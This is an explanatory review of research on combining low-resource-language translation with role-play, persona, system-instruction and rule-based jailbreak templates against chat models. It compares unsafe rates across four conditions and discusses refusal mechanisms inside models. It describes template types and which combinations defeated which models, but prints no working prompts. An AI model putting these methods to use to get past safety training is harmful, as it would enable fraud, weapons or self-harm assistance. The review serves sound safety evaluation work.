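# Combining low-resource translation with role-play and other jailbreak templates

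## Translated requests, jailbreak templates and the four conditions to compare

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or self-harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. One simple jailbreak is to translate the request into a language with little text on the web. Another is to wrap the request in a jailbreak template, a reusable text, often a role-play script, meant to make the model answer. Each method has worked on its own against many models. It is less settled whether their effects add up, strengthen each other or weaken each other when someone uses both at once.

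### Safety training and its gaps

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. It gains its knowledge and languages this way, along with some of the internet's toxic patterns. Later, people score or rank sample answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, name helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the three aims of this later stage. Training for helpfulness teaches the model to follow instructions as well as it can, while training for harmlessness teaches it to refuse instructions that could hurt somebody.

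Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 that many jailbreaks work through competing objectives, where the goal of following instructions conflicts with the goal of refusing and the model complies. They also described mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. Some such gaps are unavoidable, because no set of human preferences can cover everything in the pre-training text. Role-play templates mostly exploit competing objectives, and translation mostly exploits mismatched generalization. A translated request inside a template therefore fits what Peláez-González and colleagues call "mixed attacks", a separate category for prompts that exploit more than one weakness.

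Researchers usually measure a language's resources by its share of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much pre-training text. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count a language as low-resource if its share is under 0.1% and high-resource if it is over 1%. Kiswahili's share is 0.0095% and isiXhosa's is 0.0007%, according to *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026). The classification doesn't depend on the number of speakers, so Bengali counts as low-resource despite having about 285 million native speakers.

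Models often refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, a recurring finding in the systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models from 2024 in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource group, Gemma 2 refused the most, at 70.3%, while Qwen2.5 refused only 28.8%.

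A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so Aziz and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separately in high-resource languages, and used the difference between the two averages as a "direction" for harmfulness. This direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages far better than chance. But the harmful prompts scored lower than their high-resource counterparts, and fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. Adding more of the direction to the activations restored refusal in many cases.

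*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar weakening in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, where harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal in most language-model pairs. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), refusal directions from languages with at least partial safety alignment worked broadly in other languages, while those from strongly misaligned languages did not reliably work in any. These studies need open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. Companies that host their own models can add separate filters, so these refusal rates do not carry over directly to commercial services.

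### What the templates do

Researchers have catalogued many jailbreak templates. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families by mechanism. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the safety organisation FAR.AI, uses 67 building blocks for jailbreaks.

A persona prompt assigns the model a character said to have no limits, such as a criminal or an unfiltered AI. Fictional framing moves the request into a story, a joke or an imagined scenario. A similar template presents the request as academic research or a controlled experiment to make it seem less risky.

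A malicious system instruction depends on its placement in the system prompt, where the operator of a service sets out how a chat model should behave. The model receives this prompt before the conversation starts, and users normally do not see it. Models treat the system prompt as more trustworthy than user messages, so a template placed there has the operator's authority. Some templates in ordinary user messages imitate this by claiming administrator rights or a special mode.

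Other templates list rules that forbid the ways a model would normally decline, and often dictate the form of the answer as well. Disguised formats conceal that there is a request by presenting the harmful part as a gap in a document, an entry in structured data or a piece of code. Attackers often mix these kinds, and many well-known templates combine a persona with explicit rules.

Timm and colleagues group translation with text encodings, as a change to the content of a prompt, and keep it apart from the framings that carry the request and from the personas that support them. That is a useful way to think about the combination. Translation changes the words of the request, and the template changes what stands around them. (An attacker can translate the template too, which turns out to matter a good deal.)

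Role play may nevertheless act on much the same step inside the model as translation does. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared harmful English requests with harmless counterparts, with and without a role-play template. Where the template had reversed a refusal, the model's internal contrast between the two kept about three quarters of its strength at the request, but only about a tenth at the point where the answer begins. So here too the models seem to detect harm without acting on it. If both techniques weaken the same step, their effects might overlap instead of adding up. But Chowdhury and colleagues tested only English requests, so this remains a guess.

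Templates also work against some newer models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks, and 500 that an expert had picked, against leading commercial models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The random set contained 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

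### Scenarios, rates and judges

Deng and colleagues named the two situations in which language matters. In the unintentional scenario, someone asks a harmful question plainly in a language other than English, with no template. It is called unintentional because the person may simply be using their own language, not trying to bypass safeguards. In the intentional scenario, the same request comes with a jailbreak template.

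Studies of translated requests and of jailbreak templates usually measure the unsafe rate, the share of all responses that a judge labels harmful. The judge can be a person, another language model or a fixed rule. Many papers call the unsafe rate the attack success rate, but some use that name for a more lenient measure, the share of requests on which at least one of several attempts succeeded.

A model that barely understands a prompt may produce something incoherent or off topic, which researchers call an invalid response rather than a refusal or a harmful answer. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar label, "deflected". The study put harmful requests without templates to sixteen models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, in English and in six African languages. On average, refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages. Most of that drop was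 matched by a rise in deflections, from 6.1% to 20.1%, while the unsafe rate rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Measuring refusals alone would therefore greatly exaggerate how much more dangerous the models became.

The choice of judge can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored 150 cases of translated requests in three ways. The success rate was 96.0% under a rule that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% under a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. Any comparison between conditions therefore has to use the same judge.

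### The four conditions

To find out what translation and a template do together, a study needs four unsafe rates, from the same model and the same requests:

| | No template | With a jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|
| **Request in English** | P (plain English) | T (template alone) |
| **Request in a low-resource language** | L (translation alone) | B (both together) |

Deng and colleagues measured all four in 2023, on models that are now retired. Many studies leave one out, most often B. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, did not measure B, since they set out to compare judges rather than combine attacks. Under the judge that looked for specific and convincing answers, their three models had a P of 8.0%, an L of 2.7% and, for a science-fiction template, a T of 37.3%. The comparison is rough because translation got four tries per request and the template got one. A B of 10%, 35% or 60%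 would be compatible with those figures, but each would lead to a quite different conclusion.

A missing result cannot be calculated from the others, because the effect of one part of a prompt can depend on the rest. Chowdhury and colleagues showed this in English. They split four role-play templates into a persona, a scenario and a closing block of task and rules, and tested all eight ways of including or omitting these parts on four open models. On average, the scenario and the closing block each had a larger effect when the other was present, so testing each part alone would have missed much of their combined effect. Adding the scenario to the closing block raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing block to the scenario raised it by 53.7.

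Leaving out any of the other cells also limits what a study can conclude. Without T, a high combined rate might be due entirely to the template. Without L, a study can show that translation adds something to a template, but not whether it adds more or less than it does to a plain request. The need for P is less obvious, and is easiest to see after separating two questions that papers often conflate.

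One question is whether the combination beats each part alone, meaning B is higher than both L and T. The other is whether B is higher than predicted from the separate effects of translation and template. The interaction is the gap between B and that prediction. There are several defensible ways to make the prediction, and the simplest is to add the two effects in percentage points.

Suppose that L is 20%, T is 60% and B is 70%, so the combination beats each part alone. If P is 5%, translation alone adds 15 points to the plain rate. The prediction for the combination is then 60 plus 15, or 75%, and the actual 70% falls short of it. If P is 15%, translation alone adds only 5 points, the prediction is 65%, and the actual 70% exceeds it. Changing only P therefore reverses the answer to the second question.

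In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) address the first question, whether a combination beats the better of its parts, but use language that suits the second. They applied twelve simple prompt transformations, including translation and role play, in all 132 ordered pairs to 520 harmful requests, mostly on models from before 2025. They call a pair synergistic if it has a higher success rate than the better of its two transformations and traces of both survive in the final prompt. Most pairs did not meet this definition, even though it does not require a pair to exceed P. A pair can therefore count as synergistic while succeeding less often than its parts predict.

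Whether B beats both L and T matters to a developer who wants to know how bad an attack can get. The interaction matters more for deciding whether it is enough to test translation and templates separately, and for working out whether the two exploit different weaknesses.

### Three views of the combination

The evidence has led to three views. The first is that the weaknesses reinforce each other. A model that reacts only weakly to the harm in a Bengali request is less able to resist a template that presses it to comply, so B should be higher than the prediction. The second is that the template accounts for most of the effect. The language of the request hardly matters once the template is added, so B stays close to T. The third is that the two interfere. Translation makes the prompt harder for the model to follow, and the template works only if the model can follow it, so invalid responses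 replace harmful ones and B may fall below T. If translation alone increases harmful responses, a B below the simple sum is compatible with either the second or the third view, and distinguishing them requires comparing B directly with T.

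## The case that the two weaknesses reinforce each other

The case for reinforcement rests on the idea that translation and templates exploit separate failures of safety training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces two such failures, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, to different causes. If this is right, fixing one failure does not fix the other, and a model that resists a template or a translation alone may still fail when the two are combined.

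The argument gets stronger if developers also train models to resist the templates, and do so mostly in English. That training may carry over poorly to other languages, just as the training on plain requests does. Putting a Swahili request inside a familiar template would then weaken the defence against the template too, and the template could regain some of the strength it had before that training. If so, the two weaknesses should reinforce each other most clearly on well-defended models, where translation alone and the template alone both mostly fail.

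### Combined jailbreaks on the models of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested about thirty jailbreak methods on three 2023 models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Such requests had informed the models' safety training, so the models should have been well prepared for them. The researchers labelled the responses by hand and counted any on-topic answer as unsafe, even if it was inaccurate or unhelpful.

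Two of their simple techniques exploit competing objectives by giving instructions about how to answer. Another exploits mismatched generalization by encoding the request in a form that a capable model can decode but that safety training probably did not cover. They tested each technique alone, then all three together, then larger combinations.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
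| Instructions about how to begin | 22% | 0% |
| Instructions against refusing | 25% | 16% |
| Text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| All three | 56% | 66% |
| Best larger combination | 94% | 84% |

The three-part combination beat each of its parts on both models. On Claude, its 66% rate was higher than the sum of the three separate rates, but on GPT-4 its rate was well below their sum. With only 32 requests, one answer changes a rate by about three points. But the largest combination did about as well on 317 other requests that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks, reaching 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude.

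These results fit the theory but do not test it very directly. The three-part combination contains an encoding and two techniques that exploit competing objectives, and the study has no condition that uses those two techniques without the encoding. So the gain may come from mixing two kinds of failure, or from using more techniques at once.

Wei and colleagues also tested encodings rather than translation, though they listed translation among the disguises that could exploit mismatched generalization. The success of encodings made them cautious about claims that safety training generalizes across languages. However, an encoded request is still an English request, and a model that knows the encoding can recover it exactly. With a request in isiXhosa, it may be unclear whether the model understands the language well enough to answer at all.

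GPT-3.5 Turbo gave invalid responses to 91% of the encoded requests, and the complex combinations that worked on GPT-4 did not work on it. Wei and colleagues concluded that some weaknesses appear only once a model is capable enough to follow the attack. By the same reasoning, translation and templates might reinforce each other more as models get better at Yoruba or Javanese, unless their safety training in those languages improves too. Wei and colleagues called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

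Wei and colleagues also tried one malicious persona prompt in two positions. On GPT-4, its unsafe rate was 0% as a user message and 53% as a system instruction. As a system instruction on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 88%. (Claude v1.3 had no comparable system prompt.) So a persona that fails in one prompt may still work when something else about the prompt changes. Translation could be another such change, but they did not combine the system instruction with an encoding or another language.

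### MultiJail and its four rates

A few months later, Deng and colleagues tested translation itself. They first ran a pilot on ChatGPT with 15 harmful requests in 30 languages, and found that the unsafe rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. They then added 300 requests from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The result was a dataset called MultiJail, with three languages from each resource level:

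- Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource)
- Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium-resource)
- Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low-resource)

The researchers sent these requests to the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4. In the unintentional scenario, they sent each request unchanged. In the intentional scenario, they put the same English role-play template with explicit rules before each request, whatever language the request was in. They chose the template with the most votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks, since a malicious user might do roughly the same.

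To judge the responses, they translated them into English by machine and asked GPT-4 to label each one safe, unsafe or invalid. In the pilot GPT-4's labels had agreed closely with those of human judges. These are the average unsafe rates:

| Model | Plain English | Translation alone | Template alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 10.19% | 72.06% | 80.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 5.96% | 28.25% | 40.71% |

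The combination has the highest rate on both models. Deng and colleagues concluded that other languages make malicious instructions more effective, and people who cite the study often repeat its 80.92% figure. Most of the difference between the combination and translation alone comes from adding a powerful template. The combined rate is about eight times the translation-only rate on ChatGPT and seven times on GPT-4, but it exceeds the template-only rate by only 8.86 points on ChatGPT and 12.46 on GPT-4.

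Six of the nine languages in those averages are not low-resource. In the three that are, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, GPT-4's average unsafe rate was 10.16% with translation alone and 44.76% with the combination, which is 16.5 points above the template in English. The increase was largest in Javanese, where the combined rate was 52.38%, 24 points above the template alone. The ChatGPT results support the case much less. Its average combined rate for the three languages was 79.37%, only 7 points above the template, and in Javanese the combination produced a slightly lower unsafe rate than the template in English. ChatGPT's combined rates were also nearly flat across resource levels, which Deng and colleagues took as a sign that the template dominates.

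The models differ in the way the stronger version of the argument predicts. Translation added more on GPT-4, which resisted the template much better than ChatGPT did. GPT-4's combined rate is also above the sum of the separate effects, while ChatGPT's is slightly below it. But ChatGPT already answered nearly three quarters of the English requests inside the template, which left less room for translation to raise its rate.

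GPT-4 also gave fewer invalid responses when requests were placed inside the template. The rate fell from 13.33% to 2.22% in Javanese and from 4.13% to zero in Bengali. The English template may have helped by giving GPT-4 clear instructions in a language it knew well, so that it could answer requests it might otherwise have misunderstood. If so, a template can make a translated request easier to answer as well as harder to refuse. The language of the template would then matter, and ChatGPT's average unsafe rate did fall to 58.66% when Deng and colleagues translated the template too.

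This evidence comes from one template and two retired models. Wei and colleagues tested the same template and found an unsafe rate of 75% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude v1.3. They saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless question placed inside the template. Claude would have been a better test of whether translation can make a template work again after it has stopped working in English, but Deng and colleagues did not include it.

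### Newer models that resist each part alone

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, provide a better test. They put 200 harmful requests to six models in ten languages, with and without a jailbreak template. Their template is a set of rules that forbid refusal, together with a string of text that other researchers had optimized against GPT-4o. It isn't a persona prompt, but it exploits competing objectives in much the same way. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. On these two models, the unsafe rates in the three low-resource languages were:

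| Model and language | Plain English | Translation alone | Template alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Bengali | 4.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o, Swahili | 4.0% | 5.5% | 15.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o, Telugu | 4.0% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 38.5% |
| Sonnet 4, Bengali | 6.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Sonnet 4, Swahili | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Sonnet 4, Telugu | 6.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

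This is the best evidence for reinforcement, because in all six rows the combination has a far higher unsafe rate than either part. Sonnet 4 is the clearest example. The template failed on every English request, and translation alone did not raise the unsafe rate in any of the three languages, yet the combination worked almost half the time in Swahili. Someone who tested the parts only separately would have missed this vulnerability. A second set of 520 requests gave very similar results, with unsafe rates of 92.5% for GPT-4o in Bengali and 51.4% for Sonnet 4 in Swahili.

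Atil and colleagues report that Sonnet 4 usually resisted the template in English. They give an example of a request that it refused in English but answered in Turkish with the same template. Its defence against templates seems not to have carried over from English to Turkish.

The failure also occurs in high-resource languages. With the template, Sonnet 4's unsafe rate was 30.5% in German and 45.0% in Chinese, both higher than its rates in Bengali and Telugu. So the weakness seems to come from leaving English, and only partly, if at all, from a shortage of text on the web. On GPT-4o, by contrast, the template worked less often in Spanish and Turkish than in English, but much more often in Bengali.

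Whether the two weaknesses reinforce each other also depends on the type of attack. When Atil and colleagues rewrote the requests as logical formulas, GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 61.0% in English, 63.0% in Bengali and 54.5% in Telugu, so changing the language made little difference. Finding that a language reinforces one template is therefore weak evidence that it reinforces others.

Results also varied among the other models. On Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, the template had an unsafe rate of 47.5% in English and between 81.5% and 87.5% in the low-resource languages, which again suggests reinforcement. But on the three smaller open models, the template worked on at least 94% of the English requests, and the low-resource languages reduced its success. Atil and colleagues emphasize that, across the whole experiment, high-resource languages tend to be safer for plain requests but more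 vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their results support reinforcement on some models, especially the better-defended ones, but count against it as a general rule.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. GPT-4o judged the responses, and native speakers checked a sample of its labels in nine of the ten languages. The researchers had no annotator for Swahili, so the high unsafe rate for Sonnet 4 in that language is less certain than the rate for GPT-4o in Bengali, though it may be right. The judge could also label a response invalid, but the study reports only unsafe rates, so readers can't tell how often the models misunderstood a request.

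Comparable tests of persona prompts and malicious system instructions are hard to find for models from 2025 and 2026. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) looks at persuasive jailbreaks in Indian languages, and Akinode and colleagues included some stronger attacks in African languages, such as mixing two languages in one prompt, but neither persuasion nor language mixing is the same as a persona. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception, though it uses Arabic spelled in Latin letters instead of a low-resource language. GPT-4o's unsafe rates were 3.7% for plain English, 4.4% with a malicious system instruction, 26.9% with the respelled requests and 51.0% with both.

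### Conversations in African languages

An attacker can also spread a harmful aim over several messages that may each look harmless. Like a template, such a conversation surrounds the request with text that makes compliance more likely. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* combined this method with Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. The researchers tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and labelled the responses by hand.

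The study has a version of all four conditions, with single requests and whole conversations in both English and the African languages. But the requests and conversations come from different datasets. After discarding poor machine translations, the researchers kept 47 requests from MultiJail and 55 conversations from a collection of successful English jailbreaks. The requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the aims of the conversations, so the four rates can't cleanly measure the interaction. Comparing the same conversations in different languages is still reasonable.

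For single requests, English had the lowest unsafe rate on every model, but the rates in the African languages were also mostly low. Only DeepSeek exceeded 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Conversations produced unsafe responses far more often, and there English had the highest mean unsafe rate at 72.7%, followed by Afrikaans at 69.4%, Kiswahili at 62.3%, isiZulu at 49.1% and isiXhosa at 45.7%. If the two weaknesses had reinforced each other, the African languages should have had higher rates than English in the conversations.

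Every conversation in the collection had already worked in English, which is one reason to discount this result. The collection favors English because it leaves out conversations that failed in English but might have worked in Kiswahili. Translation quality is another reason, because it was strongly correlated with success, and the models produced more unrelated or meaningless text in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

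The researchers therefore asked native speakers to correct the first message and then continue the conversation themselves, on three of the models. The mean unsafe rate rose by over 12 points in both isiZulu and isiXhosa, to 61.7% and 58.0%. The researchers concluded that translation quality is the critical factor, but the rate also rose by 15.3 points in English, to 88.1%, where there was no translation to correct. The speakers could adapt to each reply, while the automated conversations followed a fixed script, and that alone could explain much of the increase. Afrikaans reached 89.4%, about the same as English, and the other three languages stayed well below. Deng and colleagues had also found that machine translation made little difference to plain requests on ChatGPT, with an unsafe rate of 11.15% against 10.19% for human translation.

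The study also argues that translation alone has lost most of its effectiveness since 2023, but its comparison with earlier results does not show a decline. It contrasts its own low rates with the 83.49% unsafe rate that Deng and colleagues found for Swahili on ChatGPT. That rate is for Swahili requests placed inside the English template, and their rate for translation alone was 7.94%.

Newer models can still be quite vulnerable to translation alone. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 105 harmful tasks to six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Max. Unsafe rates were at most 2.9% in English, but ranged from 3.8% to 31.4% in Zulu and from 10.5% to 52.4% in Yoruba. Akinode and colleagues found a much smaller average increase in their own test of African languages, so the size of the effect depends on the models and requests.

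Jiang and colleagues also checked whether each response showed that the model had identified the task and responded to it. GPT-4o did so for only about half of the Zulu requests and 41% of the Yoruba ones. The five newer models did so for at least 72% in both languages. A jailbreak template can only help if the model understands the request inside it. The newer models understood the translated requests much more often, but Jiang and colleagues did not add role-play templates to them.

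### How reinforcement could work inside a model

The unsafe rates show that the two weaknesses can reinforce each other, but not why. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) offer one explanation in *Minionese*, a study of three small open models from 2024 in 18 languages. They wrote a harmless counterpart to each of 385 harmful requests, with the same structure and similar length. For each language, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using only the model's activations. They also computed a refusal direction from the difference between the model's activations when it refused English requests and when it complied.

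In Ifebi and colleagues' three better-resourced groups of languages, the classifier could usually detect harm, even where the model often failed to refuse. Their explanation is that the model represents the request as harmful, but this representation lines up poorly with the refusal direction, so the signal reaching the refusal mechanism is too weak to trigger it. They call the mechanism "intact but untriggered". In the lowest-resource group, the representation of harm was itself weaker, and for Yoruba and Zulu the classifier did little better than chance in the models' later layers.

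This partly agrees with Aziz and colleagues, who found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages kept a recognizable but weaker harm signal. The two studies differ on how much of the signal survives in the languages with the least text. They used different methods and mostly different languages, so both results could be right.

A refusal threshold could explain simply why the two weaknesses reinforce each other. Suppose a model refuses whenever its harm signal is above 50, and a plain English request produces a signal of 100. If translation and a template each lower the signal by 30, either one alone leaves it at 70 and the model refuses, but together they lower it to 40 and the model answers. Translation and templates could therefore reinforce each other even if they act on the same step in the model. However, if the template alone lowers the signal by 60, the model already answers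 in English, so translation makes no difference.

That would explain why the combination added so much on Sonnet 4, which resisted each part alone, and so little on ChatGPT, where the template alone mostly worked. It would not explain why low-resource languages reduced the template's success on the smaller open models that Atil and colleagues tested. Something else, such as the models' poor understanding of those languages, must have caused that.

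The explanation also combines results from separate experiments. Ifebi and colleagues tested translation and other text changes without role-play templates, while Chowdhury and colleagues tested role play in English only. To confirm the threshold account, researchers would need to measure the signal in all four conditions on the same model.

The unsafe rates in *Minionese* should also be read with caution, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent response that was not a refusal as a success. By that measure, translation alone succeeded on 100% of Yoruba requests with Llama 3.1 8B. Some of those responses may have been harmless or useless, like the deflections that Akinode and colleagues counted separately.

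In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) suggest a mechanism that applies to persona prompts in particular. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, the same questions in 31 languages, with and without a prompt assigning it a role. The difference between its average activations in the two cases gave them an "Assistant Axis", which runs from playing a character to being the usual helpful assistant. On the English version of this axis, the model's default state was further from the assistant end in lower-resource languages, and its position had a correlation of 0.83 with the language's share of CommonCrawl.

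On their reading, a model answering in Swahili starts out closer to role play, so a persona prompt doesn't have to move it as far. The language would then directly reinforce the template. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

To test whether the axis affects harmful behaviour, Yoo and colleagues translated MultiJail's role-play template and combined it with the dataset's requests in nine languages. Qwen3-32B gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of these requests. Pushing its activations towards the assistant end reduced this to 22.9%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 57.7%, so position on the axis influences whether a persona prompt succeeds. But the 51.1% is an average over requests that were all non-English and all used the template, so it doesn't measure how much the language contributed.

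Another of their results suggests the opposite. When the researchers assigned roles in translated prompts, Qwen3-32B fully adopted the role in 82.4% of its responses in high-resource languages, but only 37.9% in low-resource ones. If low-resource languages brought the model closer to role play in the ordinary sense, the model should have adopted roles more readily in them. Its default state may be closer to role play in those languages only because it separates the two states less clearly. A persona prompt in Swahili might then need to shift the model's state less, but also be less effective at making the model play the part.

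## The case that the template does most of the work

A model that refuses a harmful question in English but answers it in Bengali may answer it in both languages once a strong jailbreak template surrounds the question. On this view, the template changes how the model decides whether to answer, so the language of the request makes little difference.

The weaker version of the claim is that the template raises the unsafe rate more than translation does, and the four rates from MultiJail already support it. The stronger version is that language makes no difference once the template is added. If the stronger version is right, a developer could test templates in English and expect much the same results in Swahili.

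### The level profile in MultiJail

The stronger version goes back to an observation by Deng and colleagues. Without a template, unsafe rates climbed as languages got scarcer on the web. With the template, they stayed fairly level:

| Model and condition | English | Other high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no template | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
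| ChatGPT, with template | 72.06% | 81.90% | 81.48% | 79.37% |
| GPT-4, no template | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |
| GPT-4, with template | 28.25% | 40.21% | 37.14% | 44.76% |

Deng and colleagues suggest that the malicious instruction dominates the model's decision, which makes the differences among non-English languages negligible. ChatGPT's results fit this hypothesis well. Its unsafe rates in Bengali and Swahili were 28.25% and 7.94% without the template, but almost identical with it, at 83.17% and 83.49%. Among the non-English languages, only Javanese, at 71.43%, fell outside the range of 80% to 84% with the template. English was also about 10 points below most of the others, but the hypothesis covers only the differences among non-English languages.

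GPT-4's results fit this case less well. Without the template, its average unsafe rate was 6.6 points higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and with the template it was still 4.6 points higher. Individual languages differed much more than these averages, with unsafe rates under the template ranging from 29.84% in Arabic to 52.38% in Javanese, and Thai and Italian both above 44%. So language still affected GPT-4's unsafe rate a good deal, but the differences no longer followed the amount of web text in each language very closely.

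Even when languages have similar rates, different requests can succeed in each. When Deng and colleagues used the template, 79.05% of requests to GPT-4 and 99.37% of requests to ChatGPT got an unsafe answer in at least one of the tested languages, far above the highest rate in any single language. They had set both models to vary their answers as little as possible, so most of this increase probably came from changing the language rather than from chance. For many requests, then, whether GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer depended on the language, even with the template.

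### Seven templates in nine languages

MultiJail used only one template, so it doesn't show whether others also even out the differences between languages. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, tested seven templates on models from 2023. They collected 745 harmful English questions from earlier studies and machine-translated them into eight other languages and back. They kept the 365 questions whose meaning survived in all eight languages.

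All seven templates used role play, usually combined with another element, such as a research setting or a claimed special mode. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four versions of Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA models. Three of the researchers labelled each response safe, unsafe or non-compliant. "Non-compliant" covered irrelevant answers and roughly matches "invalid" in other studies.

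The nine languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic, Russian, Portuguese, Japanese and Swahili. Li and colleagues call Chinese low-resource when they introduce this list, and Swahili low-resource when they discuss their results. By the CommonCrawl measure, Chinese is high-resource, Arabic is medium-resource, and Swahili is the only low-resource language. Li and colleagues left out other low-resource languages because they didn't trust machine translation enough. The study therefore covers major world languages much better than low-resource ones.

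Without a template, unsafe rates varied by language. One of the Vicuna models had an unsafe rate of 51.2% in English and 92.1% in Swahili. GPT-4's rate was about the same in every language except Swahili, where it was relatively high. When the researchers added the templates, unsafe rates rose on every model except GPT-4. Lower-resource languages still had higher rates, but Li and colleagues describe the differences as "not markedly pronounced". The gap between languages narrowed much as it did in MultiJail, which used fewer templates.

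GPT-4 is an exception to this view. A template that doesn't raise the unsafe rate can't explain most of a jailbreak's success, even if the rate is similar across languages. Perhaps GPT-4 detected these well-known templates and resisted them in every language.

The choice of questions may also have hidden some of the effect of both templates and translation. Many of the questions were about things that companies' usage policies restricted but that models readily provided. With no template, GPT-4 had an unsafe rate of 99.2% on political campaigning and 76.3% on unlicensed legal, financial or medical advice, compared with 2.7% on fraud. A template or translation can barely raise a rate of 99.2%, so averages that include such questions understate its effect on the rest.

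To compare the templates, Li and colleagues calculated a "performance change rate", which is one minus the ratio of safe responses with the template to safe responses without it. If a model gives 200 safe responses to plain questions and 50 when the same questions come inside a template, the rate is 1 − 50/200, or 0.75. A rate of zero means the template didn't change the number of safe responses, and a negative rate means the template increased it.

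On GPT-3.5, five of the templates scored between 0.67 and nearly 1, so they removed most of the safe responses. The other two had negative rates, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI had strengthened the model against them. GPT-4's rates ranged only from 0.02 to 0.28. One Vicuna model scored −6.64 on one template, mostly because it gave so few safe responses to begin with.

The performance change rate counts the loss of a safe response the same way whether the model gives a harmful answer or an irrelevant one instead. Irrelevant answers may be why GPT-4 gave slightly fewer safe responses with the templates although its unsafe rate did not rise. Li and colleagues also report the measure by template and model, not by language, so it shows how strong the templates were but not how much language still mattered once they were applied.

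### Word importance and representations in Vicuna

If the template dominates the decision, there should be some trace of this inside the model. Li and colleagues looked for one in a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model by deleting one word of the prompt at a time and measuring how much each deletion changed the model's error in predicting a given response. They call this attention visualization, though it measures each word's importance, not the model's internal attention weights.

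Importance was concentrated on a few keywords that revealed the harm when the model refused a plain question, but it was spread across the question and the template's instructions when a template worked. This fits the idea that the template dilutes the influence of words that would otherwise trigger a refusal. But a template also adds many words to the prompt, so some spreading is expected whether or not the spreading causes the jailbreak.

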